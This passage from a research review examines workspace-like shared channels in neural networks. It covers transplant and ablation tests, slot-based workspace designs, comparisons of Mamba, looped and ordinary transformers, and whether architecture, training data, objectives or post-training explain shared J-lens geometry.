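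Two networks can therefore divide the work differently even when a channel connects the same modules in both, is equally necessary and supports equally good answers. Reading the messages might reveal the difference, because a relayed message has to convey a location and a recombined one has to convey a person. But a message could contain both, and reading it would not show which the receiver uses.

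After training, another model with a workspace barely used its broadcast. The model has 5.9 million parameters and answers questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up. A single module reads the whole story, and the output stage can read the workspace directly. Two versions trained from different seeds both answered all 4,096 test questions correctly (He and Wu). In a test on 2,048 cases, neither deleting the broadcast to the modules nor replacing it with a donor's changed any answers. The module that reads the story can compute the answer without the other modules, so the broadcast isn't needed.

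Deleting everything in the workspace, including what the output stage reads from it, left only 1,534 of the 2,048 answers correct. An ordinary ablation like this would have been misleading on its own, because the workspace was useful mainly as a store for the output stage and hardly at all for communication between modules.

### Networks designed with a workspace

Researchers had been building workspaces into neural networks for several years before this test and mostly judged them by how well the networks performed. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced direct communication between the parts of a network, which they call "specialists", with a small set of shared memory slots. Each specialist is an input position in a transformer, or a separate module in some recurrent networks.

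The specialists first compete to write. Each slot produces a query from its current contents, each specialist k produces a key and a value from its state h_k, and the slots M take in

M ← softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d ) · V

where Q, K and V contain all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each slot's weights add up to 1, so one specialist's gain is another's loss. A stricter version lets only the best-matching few write. A gate then controls how much of the old contents each slot keeps. Afterwards, every specialist reads from the slots:

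h_k ← h_k + Σ_j s(k, j) · v_j

Here v_j is the value stored in slot j, and s(k, j) is the weight specialist k gives it. All specialists read the same slots, but each can weight them differently.

One benefit of using slots is that it takes less computation. Dividing a 64 × 64 pixel image into 4 × 4 patches gives 256 positions. Comparing every position with every other takes 65,536 comparisons, whereas writing to eight slots takes 2,048 and reading from them takes another 2,048. With slots, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of positions instead of its square.

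The evidence for better performance is uneven. In videos where the network must track an object that others may cover, the version with a workspace located it 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a similar transformer without one, a difference no larger than the reported variation. The gain was much clearer when a modular network predicted the paths of bouncing balls. Its score for separating the balls into different modules, where 1 is perfect, was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two workspace slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. This supports the idea that limited capacity can be useful, but the best size probably depends on the task.

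Later designs change how information enters the workspace and what happens to it there. *Associative Transformer* (2023) keeps the competition for a narrow bottleneck but adds an associative memory, which reconstructs the network's tokens from learned patterns. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) gives an artificial agent four slots but no competition. New information goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites a fixed slot if all are full. The design can therefore be used to test the effects of limited capacity and broadcast, but not of selection.

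In the model that Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, describe, a controller decides which module writes. The model adds two numbers by repeatedly adding 1, and keeps only the last digit of the sum. An input module provides one number, an increment module adds 1, and an output module gives the answer. At each step t the workspace contains

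w(t) = g_in·x_in(t) + g_inc·x_inc(t) + g_out·x_out(t)

where x is what each module contributes and the gates g add up to 1. To add 9, the trained controller opens the input gate once, the increment gate nine times and then the output gate. The workspace shows the running total at every step, so it is clear which module computes what.

The model also handled additions missing from its training data better than a standard recurrent network and a transformer in all but one condition. However, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen had designed the increment module in this version by hand, while the other networks had to learn the whole task from examples. The advantage could therefore come from the ready-made operation as much as from the workspace. A version that had to learn its modules and read handwritten digits still reached 90% accuracy, but the researchers did not include it in the comparison.

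Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) separated the contribution of selection more carefully in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*. They froze a workspace that combines several kinds of input, such as images and text, and trained only a small selector that sets how much weight each one gets. The selector made the system more robust to corrupted inputs and needed far fewer trained parameters than attention systems trained as a whole. It also transferred to a kind of input it was not trained on. Because the workspace did not change, the improvement must come from selection.

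Some recent designs place the workspace outside the neural network. In Shang's *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026), several language-model agents receive the same broadcast instead of each checking a shared memory. This kind of workspace consists of text passed between models, so it provides little evidence about channels inside a network.

He and Wu applied their test to a small four-slot workspace in the style of Goyal and colleagues, trained with two seeds. Transplanting one message gave the hybrid answer in only 235 and 213 of 512 cases. Transplanting the source's messages from three successive rounds raised this to 432 and 416, about as often as the models answered correctly when given the hybrid facts directly. The models do recombine content, but they spread it over several messages, so testing only one message would have understated how much the models use that content.

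The researchers also trained versions of AFGW with fixed, equal weights for all packets. These models recombined just as reliably when the researchers transplanted all three messages. Global workspace theory includes competition for the workspace, but a network can evidently use a broadcast without that competition.

### Applying the test to ordinary transformers

In an ordinary transformer, the shared residual stream lets information reach its destination by many routes, so researchers have to decide which activations count as the message and which components count as the receiver.

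Extra routes also make ablation less reliable. He and Wu trained two models with a second connection between the memory readers and switched off the workspace for half of the training examples. The models then lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512 when the broadcast was deleted, because they had learned to work without it. They lost 96 and 84 when it was replaced with a broadcast from an unrelated input. The models still used the workspace, since the transplant changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. A small loss after ablation therefore doesn't show that a transformer makes little use of a channel.

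He and Wu tried the test on one ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of an object. It then received a table of people and locker codes and had to give the code of the person it had named. The researchers replaced the activation at the name in an early layer with the one from a donor input that had a different owner and a different table. With this transplant, the model gave the hybrid answer, the new owner's code in the original table, in 71 of 128 cases and the donor's code in 11. Without it, the model gave the hybrid answer in 12 cases.

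The transplant changed the output in 72 cases. In 70 of these, restoring the original attention weights in later layers brought back the original answer, and installing the new weights in an untouched run reproduced the changed answer. The message therefore acts as it does in AFGW, by changing where later layers attend. However, the researchers knew in advance which token carried the information, so the experiment doesn't test a channel discovered inside a model. An early-layer activation at a name probably still consists largely of the name itself, so the transplant may do little more than replace one word with another.

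Workspace-like channels such as the one in Claude are the "natural next target", according to He and Wu. The concept swaps in Claude resemble a transplant, but most can't distinguish relay from recombination. If "ant" replaces "spider", for example, a model should answer 6 whether it looks up the number of legs (recombination) or repeats an answer already computed for ants (relay). Distinguishing the two requires inputs that differ in the facts the receiver contributes, which is easiest to arrange if the prompt supplies those facts.

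Researchers could test this with arithmetic, using (4+17)*2+7 as the recipient and (4+17)*3+5 as the donor. The intermediate results before the last addition are 42 and 63, and the answers are 49 and 68. If they transplanted the channel's contents at that stage, an output of 49 would mean that the transplant had no effect, 68 that the model relayed the donor's answer, and 70 that it added the recipient's 7 to the donor's 63. They would have to choose the layer carefully, because the channel's contents change from layer to layer. If the donor had already reached 68 by that layer, the output could be 68 even in a model that normally adds the last number to the channel's contents.

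## Is the resemblance due to architecture, training data or the training objective?

To find out why two networks resemble each other, researchers would ideally change one factor at a time. They would train several copies of a network from different seeds, then several more with another architecture but the same data and the same objective (the quantity that training tries to minimise). If S is a score of resemblance, averaged over many pairs of networks, the effect of the architecture is

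effect = S(only the seed differs) − S(seed and architecture differ)

The same subtraction works for the data and the objective. It matters because even separately trained copies of one architecture differ. A similarity score of 0.7 between two architectures would indicate a large effect if copies of a single architecture score 0.95, and no effect if they also score 0.7. But finding no effect would not prove that architecture is irrelevant, because both architectures may share the property that causes the resemblance.

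Such an experiment would be very expensive for large language models. Most of the evidence comes from models that developers trained for other purposes, and these usually differ in several factors at once.

### Architecture

Because each layer of a transformer only adds to the residual stream (an arrangement called a skip connection), the averaged Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last one is the identity matrix plus a term B for the effect of the layers in between. If u is a word's unembedding vector, its J-lens vector is

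v = (I + B)ᵀ·u = u + Bᵀ·u

With untrained layers, B is small, and the J-lens vectors at every depth are close to copies of the unembedding vectors.

When Murphy and Brostow reset the layers of ten language models to random weights but kept the trained unembeddings, late-layer CKA between families was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the trained models. The skip connections pass on a resemblance that training created in the unembeddings, so architecture alone does not account for the 0.57. If the unembeddings were random too, debiased CKA would average zero, because no two words would be more likely than any other pair to lie close together. The trained layers matter more when the comparison takes real activations into account, where replacing their Jacobians with those of random layers lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.54.

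Murphy and Brostow also changed a single part of the architecture, the normalisation. Normalisation fixes the angles within each model, so it might also explain why a rotation does nearly as well as the best linear map between models. They trained four small image classifiers on the same photographs, two with LayerNorm and two with Dynamic Tanh, which applies an S-shaped function to each coordinate separately. They then moved J-lens vectors between these classifiers and 23 language models. From language model to classifier, the rotation's share of the linear map's effect was 0.10 higher with Dynamic Tanh than with LayerNorm. In the other direction it was 0.03 higher, which is within the margin of error.

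This result is consistent with the explanation, which doesn't predict a fall here because Dynamic Tanh also rules out stretching. Apart from uniform scaling, the only linear changes of coordinates it permits are reordering the axes and flipping their signs, which are also rotations and reflections. A better test would use a replacement that permits stretching.

The convolutional video classifier has neither attention nor LayerNorm, yet its J-lens geometry matches that of five transformer families at least as well as those families match each other. A rotation between video classifiers of different families achieved 98% of the best linear map's effect. This kind of resemblance therefore does not require attention or LayerNorm. But these classifiers were trained on the same videos and labels, so the result is little evidence about networks trained on different data.

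For language models, the closest experiment to the ideal is *Towards Universality* (2024), in which Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a state-space model that carries information along the text in a running summary. Both models are similar in size, split text into the same tokens and learned from the same text collection, the Pile. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. For each Pythia feature, they then found the feature in another set that correlated with it most strongly across a million tokens of text.

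| Where they looked for the matching feature | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, autoencoders with another seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

By the formula above, changing the architecture causes a drop of only 0.02, less than the 0.05 drop from changing the model's seed. The true drop is probably somewhat larger, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many chances of a lucky match in Mamba. The average also depends heavily on simple features. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 typically respond to single tokens, on which models with the same vocabulary should agree, while features for more complex patterns mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

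Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba has a counterpart to the induction circuit. It differs in that Mamba often records information about a token in its running summary only at the next position, because a small convolution in each layer mixes neighbouring tokens first. This finding fits weak universality better than strong universality.

Later comparisons disagree. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found no systematic divergence between Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. On a matching score, 99.98% of Mamba's features fell towards the upper end, but a score that high for nearly every feature cannot distinguish good matches from mediocre ones, and Nagaraj calls the support for universality preliminary. By contrast, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba and transformer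 circuits have similar activations (0.78) but low functional similarity (0.23), and that only 5% of features transfer. Attributing that gap to architecture would also require the same scores for two transformers trained from different seeds.

None of these three studies looked for a workspace-like channel. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, did so by extending the Jacobian lens to Mamba's running summary, or state. In simplified form, each layer updates its state s at token t by

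s(t) = A·s(t−1) + B·x(t)

where x is the layer's input and the matrices A and B can themselves depend on the text. The state therefore offers a second route for passing information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang and Reid tested how well a lens could find known intermediate concepts in six kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all four Mamba models, reading the state and the residual stream together worked better than reading the stream alone on at least five of the six. For arithmetic in Mamba-2, the stream scored 0.460 and the state 0.795.

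Comparing residual streams alone could therefore miss much of the information available to a Mamba model. However, edits often failed to produce the expected answer. When researchers replaced one country with another in a two-step question, the models often gave the new country itself instead of, say, its language. So the evidence that Mamba uses this information in its reasoning is weaker than the evidence that researchers can read it. Wang and Reid also note that their models differ in training, size and ability, so they don't attribute the differences to architecture.

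Some transformers run the same layers several times. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied two of these, Ouro and Huginn, and found workspace-like representations in both. Ouro rebuilds these representations in each of its four passes through the layers, so an edit must continue through all the remaining passes. Huginn carries them through all 16 repetitions, but a given edit takes effect only within about two. Ouro could name concepts that researchers had inserted, while Huginn named none in 97 trials. Wang and Reid link this difference to the training objective, because Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token after every pass, while Huginn's developers trained it to do so only at the end. But the two models also differ in architecture, and with only one model of each kind, the study can't separate the effects of objective and architecture.

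All of these networks have skip connections. Mamba adds each layer's output to a residual stream, and the convolutional video network adds each block's output to its input. The comparisons therefore show that the resemblance doesn't require attention, but they don't include a network without a common stream that many layers write to and read from. Architecture could still be the main reason that networks develop a shared channel, even if it doesn't determine how they arrange its contents.

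### Training data

Words that often appear together could have similar vectors in every model simply because the models learned from similar text. Murphy and Brostow tested this with two summaries of word co-occurrence. One is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(s, t) = log( p(s, t) / (p(s)·p(t)) )

which compares how often the words s and t appear together with how often they would do so by chance. If each appears in 1% of passages and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts. The other summary is GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts. After the researchers removed whatever these summaries could predict from each model's table of cosines, late-layer CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

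The small drop understates the role of co-occurrence, because the removal also takes away part of the total variation against which CKA measures agreement. Suppose each model's table consists of three unrelated parts: P, which co-occurrence explains; S, which the models share for other reasons; and N, which is peculiar to the model. If the amounts are the same in every model, the two scores are

(P + S)/(P + S + N) = 0.78 and S/(S + N) = 0.72

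With a total of 1, N is 0.22, S is about 0.57 and P is about 0.21. Under these assumptions, word co-occurrence accounts for more than a quarter of what the models share, but not most of it. S could still come from the training data, because models can also learn from grammar, word order and facts stated across several sentences. The test therefore doesn't separate data from the other causes.

Public language models are also not fully independent, because even models from different families have probably trained on many of the same web pages. Two models could also develop similar channels without sharing any pages, because separate samples of the web have similar statistics. Researchers could separate these effects by training some copies of a model on non-overlapping halves of a collection and others on text from different fields or languages. If copies trained on separate halves had channels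 as similar as those of copies trained on the same half, shared pages would not be contributing to the resemblance.

Murphy and Brostow compare only words that are single tokens in every vocabulary. This may also raise the measured agreement, because models may agree less on words that some of them split into pieces.

Another link arises when developers train a model on text that other models generated. For *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders, which turn text into vectors, partly on captions from a model that takes images as input and contains Meta's Llama 3 8B. The encoders received no images themselves, but if one resembles an image model or a Llama model, some of the resemblance may come from the captions. The problem is greater when a developer trains a new model to reproduce an existing model's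 next-token probabilities, as in distillation, because the existing model supplies the objective as well as the data.

The same experiments show that training data can have a large effect when the architecture and objective stay the same. A text encoder with 33 million parameters, trained on about 145,000 photo captions, shared 3.4% of nearest neighbours with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The overlap rose to 10.8% with text paired with 2.16 million web images and to 12.5% with text from 50 million, then stayed there at 100 million. The encoders trained on more text also trained for longer, and web text covers more subjects than the photo captions, so the gain is not due to quantity alone. Data can also change how a network uses a channel. Of the two modular networks that differed only in their training data, one relayed answers and the other recombined facts.

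### The training objective

Balestriero and LeCun come closest to the ideal experiment for isolating the effect of the training objective. They trained nearly identical text encoders on the same captions, with three seeds for each of three objectives. Two of the objectives reward the encoder for giving paired texts similar vectors. One pairs fragments from different captions of the same photograph, and the other pairs two fragments from a single caption. The third objective is next-token prediction. They then compared each text encoder with a separately trained image encoder on 1,000 new photographs, measuring how many of the ten nearest neighbours matched and how often a single rotation of the vectors put the right caption among the five closest to an image.

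| Training of the text encoder | Neighbours in common | Right caption in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Different captions of one photograph | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Fragments of one caption | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Next-token prediction | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Next-token prediction on two captions together | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| No training | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The training objective makes a difference, since the gaps between objectives are several times larger than the variation between seeds. Knowing which captions belong to the same photograph does not alone explain the best objective's advantage, because next-token prediction improved very little with the same information. But all the trained encoders score well above the untrained one. The best objective gained 5.2 percentage points over no training and next-token prediction gained 3.2, so much of the resemblance arises under either objective.

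The experiment has several limitations. The next-token version uses only earlier tokens and has an output layer that the other versions lack. The encoders are small, and the scores compare ordinary activations instead of J-lens vectors. The result may also depend on which network the encoders are compared with. DINOv2 was trained to match different crops of the same photograph, and its agreement was higher with an image encoder trained on crops (14.4%) than with one trained on different frames of a video (13.2%). Agreement may therefore be highest when two networks' objectives pair inputs in similar ways.

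The training objective also affects J-lens geometry by determining what outputs a network has. Murphy and Brostow attached linear classifiers to 14 frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. The overlap with language models was 0.215 for activations but only 0.140 for J-lens vectors. The J-lens overlap rose to 0.174 when they reset the models to random weights and trained new classifiers on top. Image classifiers trained with labels from the start scored 0.245. The DINO models apparently arrange objects much as language models do, but not along the directions that affect an added classifier.

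CLIP and SigLIP 2 learn to match images with captions, using one network (or tower) for images and another for text. Murphy and Brostow computed J-lens vectors for the image towers, starting from the text towers' word vectors. The resulting vectors agreed with each other, but the agreement came from the text towers. It was just as strong when the image towers had random weights. When the part that the text towers and the final pooling step could predict was removed, agreement with language models fell to 0.07–0.13 for CLIP and 0.02–0.03 for SigLIP 2, below the 0.15 for comparable activations.

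Murphy and Brostow conclude that shared J-lens geometry seems to require training the whole network, from input to output, to predict words or classes, but their video experiments include an exception. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 to predict hidden parts of videos without labels, then trained a classifier on top. Its J-lens vectors match those of video models trained with labels as well as those models match each other, and resetting its layers sharply reduces the match. V-JEPA 2's classifier has four attention layers as well as a linear one, so it may make better use of what the encoder represents. V-JEPA 2 was also compared with other video classifiers rather than with language models. Researchers could test whether these differences explain the exception by giving the DINO models the same kind of classifier and comparing them with the same video classifiers.

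These results partly reflect the choice of the J-lens, which could miss a shared channel in a network that doesn't output words or classes.

### What theory predicts

Identifiability theory asks how far an objective determines a network's representation. In next-token prediction, the score of token v after text c is the product h(c)·w_v of the final vector and the token's output vector. Comparing each token with a reference token 0 gives

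log p(v | c) − log p(0 | c) = h(c)·(w_v − w_0)

Suppose a second model of the same width d gives exactly the same probabilities, with vectors h′ and w′. Its products must then be equal to those of the first model. Stacking the differences for d suitable tokens into matrices D and D′ gives

D·h(c) = D′·h′(c), so h′(c) = (D′)⁻¹·D·h(c)

The two models' final vectors therefore differ by an invertible linear map. Next-token prediction determines the final vector at best up to such a map, as Balestriero and LeCun conclude, because stretching h and compensating in w leaves all probabilities unchanged.

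Architecture can also contribute to the resemblance. If both models end with RMSNorm, all their final vectors have the same length, provided we treat the learned gains as part of the output weights. A linear map that preserves the lengths of sufficiently varied vectors must be a rotation or reflection, so the final vectors of two models with identical probabilities would differ only by a rotation or reflection. But real models' probabilities are only similar, and the argument doesn't apply to the intermediate layers, where the workspace-like channel lies.

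Balestriero and LeCun prove a stronger result for JEPAs. Their objective minimises the average of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

over pairs of related inputs, on the condition that each coordinate of f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Without this condition, the network could give every input the same vector. If two kinds of data, such as images and text, describe the same scenes and pair them in the same way, both encoders face the same problem. Provided the problem has only one solution up to rotation, they must reach the same one.

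Suppose an encoder gives one number to each of four equally common scenes, two with dogs and two with cars. Training matches each scene with itself 50% of the time, with the other scene of its kind 40% of the time, and with each of the remaining two scenes 5% of the time. If both dogs get 1 and both cars get −1, the average squared difference between matched scenes' numbers is 0.4, because only 10% of matches mix dogs and cars. If the first dog and first car get 1 and the others get −1, the average is 1.8. The best solution separates dogs from cars, and only its sign is arbitrary.

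If training pairs each scene only with itself, both codes give an average difference of zero. An image encoder could then learn one code and a text encoder the other, and changing signs would not make them match. Li (2026) makes this objection in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. With 60 scenes and eight coordinates, the equally good solutions form a 436-dimensional space, and the rotations of one solution cover only a 28-dimensional part of it.

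The objection applies to the idea that two descriptions of the same scene are enough, which is how Balestriero and LeCun introduce the theorem. It does not refute the theorem, which allows pairs of different but related scenes. Li also notes, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge, that the captions they used don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because a caption describes only part of a photograph. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs cases in which a looser condition, of the type used in the experiments, makes every best solution keep irrelevant details of individual inputs. The experiments are still good evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, but the theorem does not explain why.

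### Before and after post-training

Murphy and Brostow found the shared J-lens geometry in base models, which have not been through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Post-training therefore cannot be the cause of the shared geometry.

Post-training changes what the channel contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model with its base model and describes the change as the J-space acquiring the assistant's "point of view". After post-training, words for the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear in the lens while the model is still reading the user's message. When the model plays another character, words marking its responses as fictional appear. When researchers start its reply with words that go against its preferences, "BUT" appears.

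This comparison is closer to the ideal than most, because the post-trained model starts from the base model's weights. But it compares the channel's contents, not the angles between its vectors, and Anthropic changes both the data and the objectives during post-training. A model could acquire new reactions while keeping nearly the same arrangement of words. Comparing the J-lens geometry before and after post-training, in models from several developers, would test this.

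### Is a shared channel simply useful?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a common format is useful because a network can write an intermediate result once and many of its parts can read it. A language model has to chain steps of reasoning and apply the same operations in many contexts, so it could benefit from such a format whatever its exact design.

Suppose 50 components produce results that 20 others may use. The network would have to learn 1,000 connections if each pair had its own format, but only 50 ways of writing and 20 ways of reading if they all shared one. This advantage grows with the number of components that read each result, and disappears when only one does. However, results written in a shared format at the same time can interfere with each other.

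Consistent with this account, J-lens vectors in Claude interact with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other representations do, as one would expect of a format that many components write and read. But this doesn't show that usefulness caused the arrangement. Training can also leave a useful channel unused, as in the model whose story-reading module could answer every question without help.

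Usefulness also cannot explain why the geometry matches, because a network's common format would work just as well if it were stretched and every component that reads it adjusted. Usefulness is a reason to expect networks facing similar demands to develop channels with similar functions, but not to expect "France" to lie close to "Spain" in all of them. The training data could explain that similarity, since texts from many sources relate the two countries in similar ways.

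To test the argument, researchers could train small transformers on invented facts, with many seeds, and vary how many kinds of question depend on the same intermediate result. Some networks would learn to answer one kind of question about each invented country and others ten, with the same total amount of training. Researchers would then briefly train the first group on the other nine kinds, with their earlier layers frozen. Finally, they would swap one country for another in each network's activations to see how many answers depend on a common representation. If usefulness matters, swaps should change more of the answers in networks that learned all ten kinds from the start, especially when the residual stream is narrow.

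The intermediate results in such a test should never appear as outputs. In Claude, representations close to words might support reasoning only because the model learned its facts from text. A channel that formed for results the network never outputs would be evidence against that explanation. The J-lens could not detect this channel, because those results would have no trained output vectors, but transplanting activations from one input to another could.
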